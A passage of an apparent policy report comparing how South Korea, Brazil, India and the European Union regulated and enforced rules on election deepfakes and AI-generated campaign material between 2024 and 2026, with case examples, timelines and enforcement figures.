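The count also depends on how strictly the commission reads the law. Before the 2025 election, it met the companies that run South Korea's main web portals. According to Asia Business Daily's account of the meeting, *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*, any election deepfake that might cause even a slight misunderstanding was illegal. This reading will produce many more violations than one that covers only harmful deception.

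Cheaper and better tools probably explain much of the rise between 2024 and 2025. But the tools kept improving after that, and the 2026 total looks only slightly higher than the 2025 total. The commission had about 500 people looking for such posts in 2025 and 440 in 2026. The similar totals may partly reflect how many posts that many people can handle.

Deepfakes were also a small part of the commission's work online. It detected 251,379 illegal posts across the four national elections from 2022 to 2025, according to figures in Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong*. About 70% broke rules on publishing opinion polls, and about 4% involved deepfakes. The ban did not yet exist during the two elections in 2022.

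The commission cannot delete posts itself. Domestic platforms took an average of 3.5 days to remove illegal election posts of all kinds, while foreign platforms took 13.6 days. A fake that appears on a foreign platform in the last two weeks of a campaign could easily stay up until the vote. Of the posts the commission had reported, 11,105 were still online, three-quarters of them on Facebook and Instagram.

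### The first complaint and the first penalties

News reports disagree about when the commission first used the law. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* gives May 29, 2025, while Korea JoongAng Daily gives February 9, 2026. The two complaints concerned different parts of the law, and the May 2025 one came first.

| Date | Event | Part of the law | Days after the law took effect |
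|---|---|---|---|
| May 29, 2025 | Complaint against three YouTube channel operators | 90-day ban | 486 |
| December 22, 2025 | Commission announces fines for two people in Andong | Labelling duty | 693 |
| February 9, 2026 | Complaint against a would-be candidate in Ulsan | False information spread by deepfake | 742 |
| December 3, 2026 | Court announces his conviction | False information spread by deepfake | 1,039 |

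In a complaint filed five days before the election, the commission accused the YouTube operators of posting images of the two main presidential candidates in prison uniforms, and videos in which AI newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. The outcome of the complaint is not known. Police referred three people to prosecutors over deepfakes in that election, who may be the same three operators.

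The man in Ulsan, who wanted to run for head of one of the city's districts, posted a fake news report with an AI-generated anchor, claiming that TIME magazine had picked him as the person to lead the district. The commission complained to the police 24 days before the 90-day window for the June 2026 elections opened, so the ban could not have applied. Korea JoongAng Daily calls this the first complaint since the deepfake provisions became law, but *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결* (이, 2026) describes it more precisely as the first under the tougher clause on false information. The man left the race in February, two weeks after the complaint, and the court later fined him 2 million won, about $1,400.

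The fines in Andong, a city in North Gyeongsang Province, were the first penalty under any part of the law, which makes the enforcement lag 693 days. One resident had used AI to make a song praising the head of a local government and played it to voters in public. Another had shared it in a group chat. 이 (2025) reported in *안동시선관위, AI 활용 지자체장 찬양 노래 만든 제작자에 과태료 500만원 부과* that each had to pay 5 million won because the song carried no label. The election commission also reported the song's maker to the police for campaigning too early, an offence unrelated to AI.

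Both known penalties were for flattering material, whereas the public worries mostly about deepfakes that attack opponents. Neither penalty was imposed under the 90-day ban, the harshest and best-known part of the law. By December 2026, the ban had been law for more than 1,000 days without a known penalty.

More cases are pending. Police investigated 87 people over illegal campaigning with deepfakes and similar material in the 2026 elections and referred 26 to prosecutors, according to *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026). The share referred rose from 12% in 2025 to 30%, possibly because investigators had stronger cases or understood the law better. These police figures are final because South Korea generally allows only six months after an election to prosecute election crimes. By comparison, the FEC has five years to seek civil penalties.

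The increase in investigations does not prove that the offence became more common. In 2026 the police handled all election crimes for the first time, with a dedicated force of 2,096 officers. They investigated 8,192 people for election crimes, twice as many as in the previous local elections. About 1% of them were investigated over deepfakes.

An investigation into deepfakes can also lead to charges for other conduct. In the race for governor of South Gyeongsang Province, someone in a candidate's campaign allegedly made and spread AI videos to defame an opponent, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation in South Korea's Gyeongnam Governor* (2026). Police raided the provincial government's offices on June 9, six days after the vote. Prosecutors charged ten people, but 정 (2026) reports in *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져* that the charges concerned payments for making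 promotional videos and public officials' involvement in the campaign.

In practice, the commission uses the law mainly to get posts removed and seeks prosecution only in cases it considers deliberate or malicious. By May 20, 2026, it had sent 8,832 deletion requests but had filed only two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings.

### Detection and staffing

South Korea already had a system for policing election posts when it banned deepfakes. In January 2022, almost two years before the ban, the commission had about 570 people in 18 teams looking for false and slanderous election posts. It also had software that searched for keywords and ranked posts by how likely they were to be illegal. The team of 440 that it set up in December 2025 did much the same job but also looked for deepfakes.

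The newer part is a program for recognising AI-made media, which the interior ministry and the National Forensic Service said in July 2025 they had finished. It checks the overall flow of a video and, at the same time, looks for traces of manipulation in particular areas such as the face. Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025) reports that the forensic service had analysed 15 cases with it in the first half of that year. The ministry planned to use it at full scale for the first time in the 2026 local elections. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a program called Aegis that the forensic service developed with the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. It is probably the same program or a version of it. An election official told the newspaper that staff increasingly depended on Aegis because they could not recognise many fakes by eye.

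The ministry puts the program's accuracy at about 92%. Suppose staff check 1,000 suspicious videos, of which 100 are fake, and the program correctly identifies 92% of the fakes and 92% of the real videos. It would catch 92 fakes but also flag 72 real videos, so more than four in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Staff would need to check each warning before asking a platform to delete anything. Lin and colleagues also found that commercial detectors often did worse on real-world political posts than their makers advertised.

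Even a perfect deepfake detector could not show whether a post is illegal, because that also depends on whether the person who posted it was campaigning.

### Fans, satire and the Constitutional Court

The ban covers admiring posts by ordinary supporters as well as attacks by rival campaigns. The commission warned voters about this in April 2025, when AI-made profile pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli were popular. According to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, the commission's examples of illegal acts included making an AI image or voice of a candidate one likes and posting it with a recommendation. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why they interfere with posts made out of "fan support".

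Such posts can be minor. An image from May 2026 seemed to show Cho Kuk, a candidate for parliament, from behind as he carried shopping bags through a market. Thousands of people viewed it before it was known to be AI-made, and Cho's campaign denied making it. The image might have made Cho seem down-to-earth, but it did not attribute false statements to anyone. Some politicians argue that policing everything supporters make is unrealistic, and that AI could make campaigns much cheaper.

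Legal critics object that prosecutors do not have to show any harm. Earlier Asian laws against false news generally applied only when the false information was likely to damage something specific, such as public order, according to Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024). The South Korean law punishes simply making or sharing the material. This should make cases easier to prove, and *Every Fake You Make* predicts that other governments will copy the approach for that reason. But the law has led to few prosecutions in South Korea so far, perhaps because the commission usually accepts deletion instead.

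Open Net Korea challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court on October 1, 2025, 611 days after it took effect. The group objects that the ban applies regardless of whether the content is true, the person shown agreed, or the material is labelled. The ban could cover satire, a reconstruction of a real event that nobody filmed, or a virtual persona that hides the identity of a voter who fears retaliation. Open Net Korea wants the state to rely on the older offence of spreading false information.

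The law covers only material that is hard to tell from reality, so an obvious cartoon or an absurd parody should be legal. That limit protects much less of this speech if officials treat any chance of misunderstanding as a violation. The challenge is probably strongest on labels. A clearly labelled video deceives few people, but Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026) reports that the interior minister confirmed in April 2026 that campaigning with AI was illegal during the 90-day window even if the material was labelled.

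Supporters of the ban can reply that people crop out labels when they repost videos, and that officials cannot check each of thousands of posts for harm in the weeks before a vote. Open Net Korea quotes an earlier ruling in which the court held that for political expression "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception". No decision on the complaint is known, and the ban remained in force for the 2026 elections.

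## Brazil and India: rules issued without a new law

South Korea needed an act of parliament to ban election deepfakes. On February 27, 2024, the court that runs Brazil's elections banned them on its own authority, 222 days before that year's municipal vote. India's government and election commission also acted without parliament that spring, but they mostly issued advice. The government dropped its most ambitious demand after 14 days.

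### Why a Brazilian court writes election rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE, its Portuguese initials) organises elections and judges disputes about them. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, the electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser traces this arrangement to the period before 1930, when many Brazilians believed elections were fraudulent. Reformers thought legislators had too much at stake to run elections fairly, so in 1932 they gave the job to judges. Three of the TSE's seven members come from the Supreme Court, two from another high court, and two are lawyers whom the president appoints from the Supreme Court's lists.

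Before each election, the TSE issues resolutions that explain how election law applies. Congress widened the court's authority over digital technology in 2009, partly because technology often changes faster than legislation. But Neisser says the court may not use resolutions to create new prohibitions or punishments.

The law also requires the TSE to issue its instructions by March 5 of an election year, and the TSE adopted its 2024 deepfake rules seven days before that deadline. The deadline probably explains much of the TSE's speed, because it forces the court to revisit its rules before every election. The FEC, by contrast, took 434 days to decide whether to open its rules at all.

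At least three audio deepfakes had circulated in WhatsApp groups before the court acted, according to DFRLab's *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024). They made likely mayoral candidates seem to insult public servants or opponents. DFRLab does not date the recordings, so it is not known how long the court took to respond after the first one.

### What the 2024 resolution requires

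The main provisions of TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) are these:

| Subject | Rule | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made campaign material | Must carry a prominent notice that it is artificial and name the technology | Removal |
| Campaign chatbots and avatars | May not pretend to be the candidate or another real person | Removal |
| Deepfakes | Nobody may use synthetic audio or video of a person to help or harm a candidacy | Loss of candidacy or office |
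| Manipulated content that spreads plainly false or out-of-context facts | Banned if it could harm the fairness of the election | Loss of candidacy or office |
| Platforms | Must immediately remove several kinds of content, including AI material without the required label | Shared liability for the content |

Brazil's deepfake ban, like South Korea's, covers fictional people and applies even if the person shown has agreed. Unlike South Korea's, it is not limited to the 90 days before a vote. But it covers only audio and video, so a campaign can use an AI-made photograph if it labels the image and does not use it to spread harmful falsehoods.

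Campaigns do not have to label routine work such as improving picture quality, designing a logo or placing a candidate and a supporter in the same photograph.

Google and Meta asked Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, to remove their liability for what users post. The court refused, and by May 2024 Google and X had stopped selling political ads in the country.

### The objection that the court is making law

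The liability rule drew the strongest criticism. CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression, points out in *Judicial Activism or Democratic Safeguard?* (2024) that two federal laws made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order. CELE argues that a resolution may fill in the details of those laws but may not contradict them. The TSE had held public hearings on its draft resolutions and received 945 written comments, but the liability rule was not in the drafts.

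CELE also expected platforms to delete lawful posts to protect themselves. In *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, Leite and Azeredo (2025) describe how this could happen. Someone posts a genuine old video of a candidate defending a position the candidate has since abandoned. The candidate reports it as an unlabelled AI fake, and the platform deletes it without asking the person who posted it.

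The deepfake ban is easier to defend because it did not contradict an existing statute in the same way. To stay within the limit Neisser describes, the resolution treats a deepfake as a form of "abuse of political power" and misuse of the media, and punishes that abuse with loss of candidacy or office. Fines come from the federal election law, though judges had to extend that law too. The TSE holds that a fine its critics had tied to anonymous posts also applies to people who abuse free expression under their own names.

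Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, told Courthouse News that AI in campaigns was "largely uncharted territory" for the TSE because no clear law covered it. The court's supporters can reply that someone had to act before the October elections. Congress had been debating a bill on online platforms since 2020, and DFRLab reports that the platforms had worked to defeat it.

In December 2023, the Supreme Court had also upheld an earlier TSE resolution on election falsehoods, as Leite and Azeredo note. The decision is good evidence that the TSE's powers are wide, but the court's review is a weaker check than it looks because three of the TSE's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court.

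### How regional courts applied the ban

Brazil's regional electoral courts had to apply the new rules to thousands of local contests. Leite and Azeredo searched for rulings by panels of regional judges that mentioned AI between March 1 and December 31, 2024, and found 310. Not all of them concerned the resolution, so this is not a count of deepfakes. The cases they discuss in detail had quite different outcomes:

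| Place | What someone posted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Icatu, Maranhão | An AI-made news bulletin in which a famous newsreader announced that the town's missing councillors had been found | Allowed as humour |
| Sergipe | A WhatsApp video with a faked voice, in which a candidate praised a rival | Allowed, because nothing showed that it had spread widely |
| Santa Luzia, Maranhão | An Instagram video in which politicians seemed to confess to belonging to a corrupt gang | Illegal |
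| Another case in Maranhão | A video with a faked voice, shared in an open WhatsApp group of more than 700 people | Illegal |
| Ipojuca, Pernambuco | Videos with faked speech that accused two politicians of crimes | Illegal, after a lower court had imposed a fine of 20,000 reais |
| Minas Gerais | A council candidate's video with audio that a lower court considered fake | Disqualification overturned |

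Judges considered whether a fake was funny or crude and how many people had received it. The deepfake ban mentions none of these factors. The judges drew partly on older rules on campaign speech, under which messages in private WhatsApp groups usually do not count as campaign advertising.

Judges who agreed on what to ask could still disagree about the answer. The Santa Luzia court accepted that a lawyer might find the editing crude, but thought voters in a town with an electorate of about 45,000 might not. In Pernambuco, the court found the speech so obviously fake that no expert was needed to confirm it, but still held the people who shared it responsible.

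The Minas Gerais case shows how hard it is to impose the harshest penalty. A lower court had barred the candidate from elections for eight years and fined her 50,000 reais, partly for repeatedly disobeying court orders. The regional court threw out the judgment because nobody had forensically examined the audio. The appeal judge and the regional prosecutor both saw signs of editing, but the judge could not be sure that anyone had used AI. None of the cases Leite and Azeredo describe ended in a lasting disqualification.

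The rules also reached further than DFRLab had expected. In May 2024 it wrote that they focused on media from campaigns and did not cover people with no link to a campaign. The two people fined in Ipojuca were citizens who had shared the videos.

CELE dates the resolution's publication to March 1, 2024. The date of the first penalty under it is unknown, but the Ipojuca fine came before the end of that year, so the enforcement lag was at most 305 days, compared with 693 days in South Korea.

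### The Fortaleza case

In the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, Evandro Leitão posted a TikTok video that used AI to alter the speech of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that each said a phrase meaning roughly "I'm with Leitão". A judge fined him 15,000 reais (about $3,000). The regional court cancelled the fine because it thought the video could neither help nor harm anyone's candidacy.

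A TSE justice restored the fine, and Leitão appealed to the full court. His lawyers argued that the video was an obvious joke with crude editing, and that regional courts had come to require that a deepfake look believable. The full court unanimously rejected these arguments on May 8, 2026. In TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), the justices held that the ban has an "objective nature", so nobody has to prove that a fake could mislead voters.

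The judgment came 579 days after the first round of the election, so regional courts went through the whole 2024 campaign without a ruling from the full court on whether a crude or funny deepfake was illegal. Leitão had won the race, and the case concerned only the fine. In 2025, single justices of the TSE had already upheld fines in two similar cases, one over a fake endorsement by Donald Trump.

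### The 2026 rules

The TSE took 77 days to revise its rules for the 2026 general election, counting from December 15, 2025, when Justice Kassio Nunes Marques was appointed to lead the work. The court held a public hearing in February and unanimously approved the changes on March 2, three days before the legal deadline and 216 days before the vote.

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) applies to AI companies as well as campaigns and social media platforms. A chatbot may not rank or recommend candidates, give an opinion on them or suggest how to vote, even if a user asks. AI services may not make sexual images of candidates either.

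Another rule bans publishing new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label, from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after. The ban also covers reposts and paid promotion, but only of synthetic material that depicts such a person. Courthouse News describes it more broadly, as a ban on all AI-made campaign material during that period.

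Unlike California's 120-day ban, the blackout targets the last few days before the vote, when there is little time to expose a fake. Brazil has both a short blackout and a longer ban, so a court could in principle strike down or narrow the longer ban and still leave voters some protection in the last three days.

The TSE also addressed the difficulty of proving that a recording is fake. If proof would be too hard for the complainant, a judge may now require the person who posted the content to show how they used AI and that the information is true. This could have helped in a case like the one in Minas Gerais, but it could also hurt someone who posts a genuine leaked recording and cannot say how it was made.

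The chatbot rule is hard to enforce. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, told Courthouse News that companies might have to change how their systems work because they could not easily build a separate version for one election. Neisser said the TSE had worked with social media companies since 2018 but had no such relationship with OpenAI and probably would not have one in time for the vote. No penalty under the rule is known.

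### What counts as a deepfake?

The 2024 resolution allows labelled AI content but bans deepfakes, even labelled ones. That distinction was clearer when most deepfakes began with real footage. Coura, Liz and Gomes point out in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that AI can now produce the same result without original footage, and argue that the rules therefore treat similar material inconsistently. For example, a campaign ad with a fictional shopkeeper generated by AI seems to be legal under one article if labelled, but illegal under the next, which bans synthetic video of fictional people.

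The TSE faced this problem during the 2026 campaign. On July 25, the Liberal Party nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president at its convention. The party showed an AI-made video there of his father, former President Jair Bolsonaro, who was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. In the video, the former president appeared to ask supporters to welcome his son's candidacy.

Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reported that Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes and Nunes Marques, by then president of the TSE, took opposing views of the video. *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (Fuzeira, 2026) reported that in mid-August the TSE's own members still disagreed about how broadly the ban applied and how to punish campaigns that broke it. They discussed the matter privately on August 18, two days after the usual start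 of official campaigning.

A week later Justice André Mendonça proposed reserving the word "deepfake" for audio and video realistic enough to seem authentic (Fonseca, *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições*, 2026). The court adopted a version of this on September 1 by 5 votes to 2. Its definition requires a degree of realism (AP, *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*, 2026).

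In a separate vote, the justices decided 4–3 not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. They reasoned that the video was made for a private event before his candidacy was official, so it was not a political ad for the public. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, summarises the result as a finding that the video did not qualify as a deepfake, but AP's account suggests the reason was that it was not campaign advertising.

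That reasoning leaves a gap in the 2024 resolution, which extends the deepfake ban to political content outside the official campaign. A party can now argue that a convention is private even when the whole country hears about what it showed there.

The realism test is also hard to reconcile with the Fortaleza judgment, issued 116 days earlier. Leitão's lawyers had argued for a similar test, and the court ruled against them unanimously. The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, because a fake can look realistic without misleading anyone. But a candidate with a crude, jokey video had a much better defence in September than in May. The September ruling came 917 days after the court adopted the ban, and weakened it enough to count as a partial reversal.

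There were good reasons for the change. A ban that covers every cartoonish AI voice restricts a lot of harmless speech, and the older wording had already confused regional courts. But the timing was poor, because campaigns learned of the new test only 33 days before the first round. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the decision could affect more than 50 pending cases.

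### The October 2026 elections

Brazil voted on October 4 and held a presidential runoff on October 25. No total is known for deepfake cases, removals or penalties in these elections, so it is unclear whether the blackout or the realism test made much difference.

The TSE did act quickly against other online content. On October 20, five days before the runoff, it unanimously upheld the removal of posts that linked Flávio Bolsonaro to a police investigation, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Upholds Flávio Post Ban 20 Oct* (2026). *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* (Morales, 2026) reports that the court also barred the politicians Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal from making false posts until the runoff, with a fine of about $20,000 per post. Neither report mentions AI, so the orders are evidence that the court can enforce its rules during a campaign, but not that it did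 so against deepfakes.

### India's advisory and its reversal

India held its 2024 general election in seven phases between April 19 and June 1. On March 1, 49 days before voting began, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent platforms an advisory on AI. The ministry told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. They also had to label such models as unreliable, mark synthetic media that could mislead people, prevent their AI tools from threatening the electoral process, and report back within 15 days.

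The immediate trigger seems to have been a chatbot's answer rather than a deepfake. About a week earlier, Google's Gemini had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, accused Google of breaking Indian law.

Start-up founders and investors objected that a permission requirement would slow Indian companies down and favour large ones. Lawyers questioned whether the ministry had any power to license AI models. Chandrasekhar replied within days that the requirement was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the advisory had not made this clear.

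On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the warnings about unreliable models and the request to label synthetic media.

The ministry responded in about a week and reversed the main part of its response 14 days later. A public consultation might have brought out the same objections before publication. Brazil's hearings gave companies and campaigners a chance to comment on most of the text, but they did not prevent every dispute, since the TSE added its liability rule afterward.

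### Three hours to remove a fake

The Election Commission of India, which runs the country's elections, issued its own advisory on May 6. Voting had begun 17 days earlier, and two of the seven phases were over. The commission told parties not to publish deepfakes and to remove any on their accounts within three hours of noticing them. It also told them to warn the member responsible and report unlawful content to the platform.

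The three-hour deadline had two weaknesses. It started only when a party noticed the fake, which is hard for outsiders to tell, and it applied to parties but not to the many supporters and anonymous accounts that also share political videos. The advisory created no new penalty. Police could still use older laws against forgery or impersonation, and the commission's code of conduct allowed it to reprimand candidates or temporarily stop them from campaigning.

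| Measure | Date | Timing | Strongest consequence | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's TSE resolution | February 27, 2024 | 222 days before the vote | Loss of candidacy or office | Court narrowed the ban on September 1, 2026 |
| Indian ministry's advisory | March 1, 2024 | 49 days before voting began | No new penalty | Ministry dropped the permission requirement after 14 days |
| Indian election commission's advisory | May 6, 2024 | 17 days after voting began | No new penalty | No reversal known |

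The first Brazilian and Indian measures came only three days apart, but Brazil's was much stronger because the TSE could write a binding rule, hear complaints about it and punish people who broke it. Neisser estimates that Brazil's electoral courts can remove content in an hour or two, when an ordinary court might take a month. India's commission had no comparable power to disqualify a candidate over a deepfake and had to rely on parties, platforms and the police.

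### India's binding rules for platforms

India made labels mandatory in February 2026, nearly two years after the first advisory. It again did so without a new act of parliament, by amending rules under its information technology law of 2000. Platforms must ensure that realistic synthetic audio and video carry a clear label and, where possible, hidden information about their origin. Large social media companies must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. An earlier draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image, but the government dropped this requirement after companies objected.

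The amended rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order. This limit applies year-round to all unlawful content, not just election deepfakes. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

The new deadline is much stronger than the one the election commission gave parties in 2024, because it runs from an official order and missing it has a legal consequence. It also raises the problem that CELE identified in Brazil. A company with three hours to act has little time to check whether an order is lawful or a video is fake, and deleting the post is usually safer for the company.

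## The European Union: a long law and a short guideline

Brazil's electoral court and India's ministries acted quickly because they relied on powers they already had. The European Union (EU) also acted quickly under existing powers when its executive, the European Commission, published election guidelines for large online platforms 47 days after releasing a draft for comment. But the EU was also passing a new law, the AI Act. The act's requirement to label deepfakes took effect on August 2, 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed the law and 784 days after the 2024 European elections.

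### The AI Act's five years

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the generators that alarmed election officials in 2023 existed. In one sense the law was early, so there is no triggering event from which to measure its delay. But it needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and they did not sign it until June 13, 2024. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the law appeared in the EU's official journal on July 12, which was 33 days after the European elections ended.

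Two duties in Article 50 of the law concern deepfakes. Companies that supply AI generators must put a machine-readable mark in the output, so that software can recognise it as artificial. Organisations, such as political campaigns, that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Both duties were due to start 751 days after the law's publication, on August 2, 2026. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that is long enough for nearly six doublings.

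Despite the long wait before the duties in Article 50 began, the Commission was late in explaining them to companies. It opened a consultation on its draft guidelines on May 8, 2026, and took comments until June 3, according to CMS's *EU AI Act Developments* (2026). That left 60 days to finish the guidelines before the duties began.

### Did the August date hold?

In the summer of 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The date stayed the same for deepfake labels but changed for some of the machine-readable marks.

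| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| Mark the output of generators launched on or after August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| Mark the output of generators already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Follow the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
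| Stop offering AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent | None, because the ban is new | December 2, 2026 |

Older generators got an extra 122 days to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) calls this a "narrow exception", but it covered every generator on sale in the EU before August 2, including any still available from the 2024 campaigns. Deepfakes made before August 2 need no label, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

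The high-risk rules were delayed by 487 days because the technical standards, official guidance and national authorities they depend on were not ready, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The extra time for older generators may have a similar explanation, given how late the Article 50 guidance was. A company also needs time to add a reliable mark to an existing product.

The amendment was nearly too late. Negotiators reached a preliminary agreement on May 7. Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The official text, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. Companies could guess the outcome from May, but those that relied on the extra time took a risk, because the amendment was not yet law.

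This delay is probably too small to count as a reversal of the deepfake rules. No penalty under Article 50 is known as of early December 2026, four months after it began to apply.

The marks will also miss some of the fakes most likely to cause trouble. Cakiroglu and colleagues chose to test open video generators because their output carries no mark for a detector to find. Their study appeared in November, when older generators still had a few weeks left to comply, so the missing marks do not show that anyone broke the law. But people who downloaded a model that adds no marks before December can keep using their copy. Cakiroglu and colleagues also note that platforms do not label AI-made political clips consistently.

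### Guidelines in 47 days

The Commission could move faster on platforms because it was using an existing law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These duties began to apply to the first 19 services at the end of August 2023. Article 35 lets the Commission issue guidelines on a particular risk, and the election guidelines were the first it issued under that article.

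The Commission published a draft on February 8, 2024, according to its *Guidelines for Providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). It took comments for 28 days and published the final version on March 26, 19 days after comments closed and 72 days before voting began on June 6. The FEC took 297 days after its comment period closed to produce a draft decision. It had far more comments to read than the Commission, which received 77, but the larger difference is probably that the Commission had already decided to act.

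The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on April 26, according to its *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (2024), so the whole process took 78 days. Both figures somewhat understate the Commission's response time because they count from its own draft rather than from an outside event. Voice cloning had been available to the public since early 2023, so counting from the tools' release would give more than a year.

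### What the Commission asked of platforms

The final text, European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), treats making fakes and spreading them as separate problems. For services that people can use to create AI content, the Commission recommended:

- watermarks, metadata or similar techniques that make the output detectable, above all when it concerns candidates, politicians or parties
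- filters that block requests for deceptive election content
- tests of how the system handles election questions, by internal and outside experts, before its release
- warnings about possible errors, with a suggestion to check official sources.

For services that people can use to spread AI content, the guideline recommended clear labels on deepfakes that remain when other users share them. It also recommended that platforms look for watermarks and other signs of AI, make advertisers label AI-made ads, and limit how far their recommendation systems spread deceptive AI content.

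The guidelines define deepfakes broadly. The term covers both manipulated and synthetic material, including false pictures of places and events as well as people. A realistic fake image of a burning ballot box would count even with no candidate in it.

Much of this came from the AI Act, which was not yet law. In the guidelines, the Commission asked platforms to follow the Act's marking and labelling duties 859 days before those duties started to apply. The request came in time for the June elections, but the Commission could not yet require labels.

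The guidelines' legal force lies between advice and a binding rule. Platforms do not break the law just by ignoring a recommendation, and the Commission accepts that the right measures differ between services. But the law does require platforms to reduce risks to elections, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Eunews reports that platforms choosing other measures must show the Commission that these work equally well. The FEC's interpretive rule created no comparable pressure to comply.

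The guidelines had two practical weaknesses. Many of the recommendations on AI apply only as far as they are "technically feasible", and detectors of the time often failed on fakes in circulation. The DSA's size threshold also left out some companies that made AI tools. The first 19 services designated under it included Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and the search engines Google and Bing, but not Midjourney or ElevenLabs. The Commission could press Microsoft about images made through Bing, but it had no such power over a small company whose voice clones ended up on Facebook.

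Time was also short. The Commission recommended having election measures in place one to six months before an electoral period. Six months before the June vote was early December 2023, two months before the draft existed.

### The exercise of April 24

The Commission held an exercise with platforms 43 days before the vote and two days before it formally adopted the guidelines. It invited Meta, TikTok, X and others, but participation was voluntary (Kroet, 2024, *Meta, TikTok, X invited to stress test DSA election guidelines*). National regulators and civil society groups also took part.

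Participants worked through invented scenarios based on past attempts to manipulate elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission stress tests platforms’ election readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2024). ANSA's *EU stress tests platforms' election readiness against manipulation* (2024) reports that deepfakes were among the subjects. An exercise like this can show whether a platform knows which regulator to call outside working hours, but it is less useful for finding out whether the platform's software would detect a deepfake.

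The European Commission recommended that platforms review each election afterwards and publish how long they took to respond when users or outside groups flagged content. Those figures would make it possible to compare the platforms' speed with that of election commissions, whose decisions have public dates.

### The regulation on political advertising

The EU's third instrument covers political ads, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU published it in its official journal on March 20, 2024. Its definitions and a rule against discrimination applied from April 9, which was 58 days before the European elections. The rest, including the main transparency duties, applied only from October 2025.

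Under the regulation, viewers should be able to find out who paid for an ad, how much they spent and why they are seeing it. This would help with a deepfake that someone pays to promote, but the sponsor's name does not tell viewers that the picture is fake, so the regulation does not fill the gap left by the late AI Act. The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) lists both laws among the EU's tools for elections, but at the time of the vote, most of the regulation did not yet apply and the AI Act was not in force.

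Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political ads in the EU rather than work under the new rules. Both said the regulation created legal uncertainty and was too difficult to put into practice. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit, because the definition covers not only paid messages from politicians and parties but also messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a piece of legislation. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a charity's ad about clean rivers counts as political if it runs while parliament is debating a water bill.

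The complaint about practical difficulty is weaker. The DSA already required the largest platforms to keep a searchable archive of all their ads, and the companies had about 18 months after the regulation was published before most of it applied. Google had also stopped selling political ads in Brazil in 2024, after the electoral court there required platforms selling them to keep a detailed, up-to-date archive. In both places, rules meant to make political ads more transparent led a large company to stop selling them.

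The Commission had foreseen that some platforms would refuse political ads, and its 2024 guidelines told them to have efficient verification systems and to enforce the refusal properly. Such a ban is hard to enforce because people can pay someone with a large following to praise a candidate without buying an ad from the platform. TikTok already banned political ads in 2024, and Romania's presidential election that year showed how little such a ban may achieve.

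### Romania's annulled election

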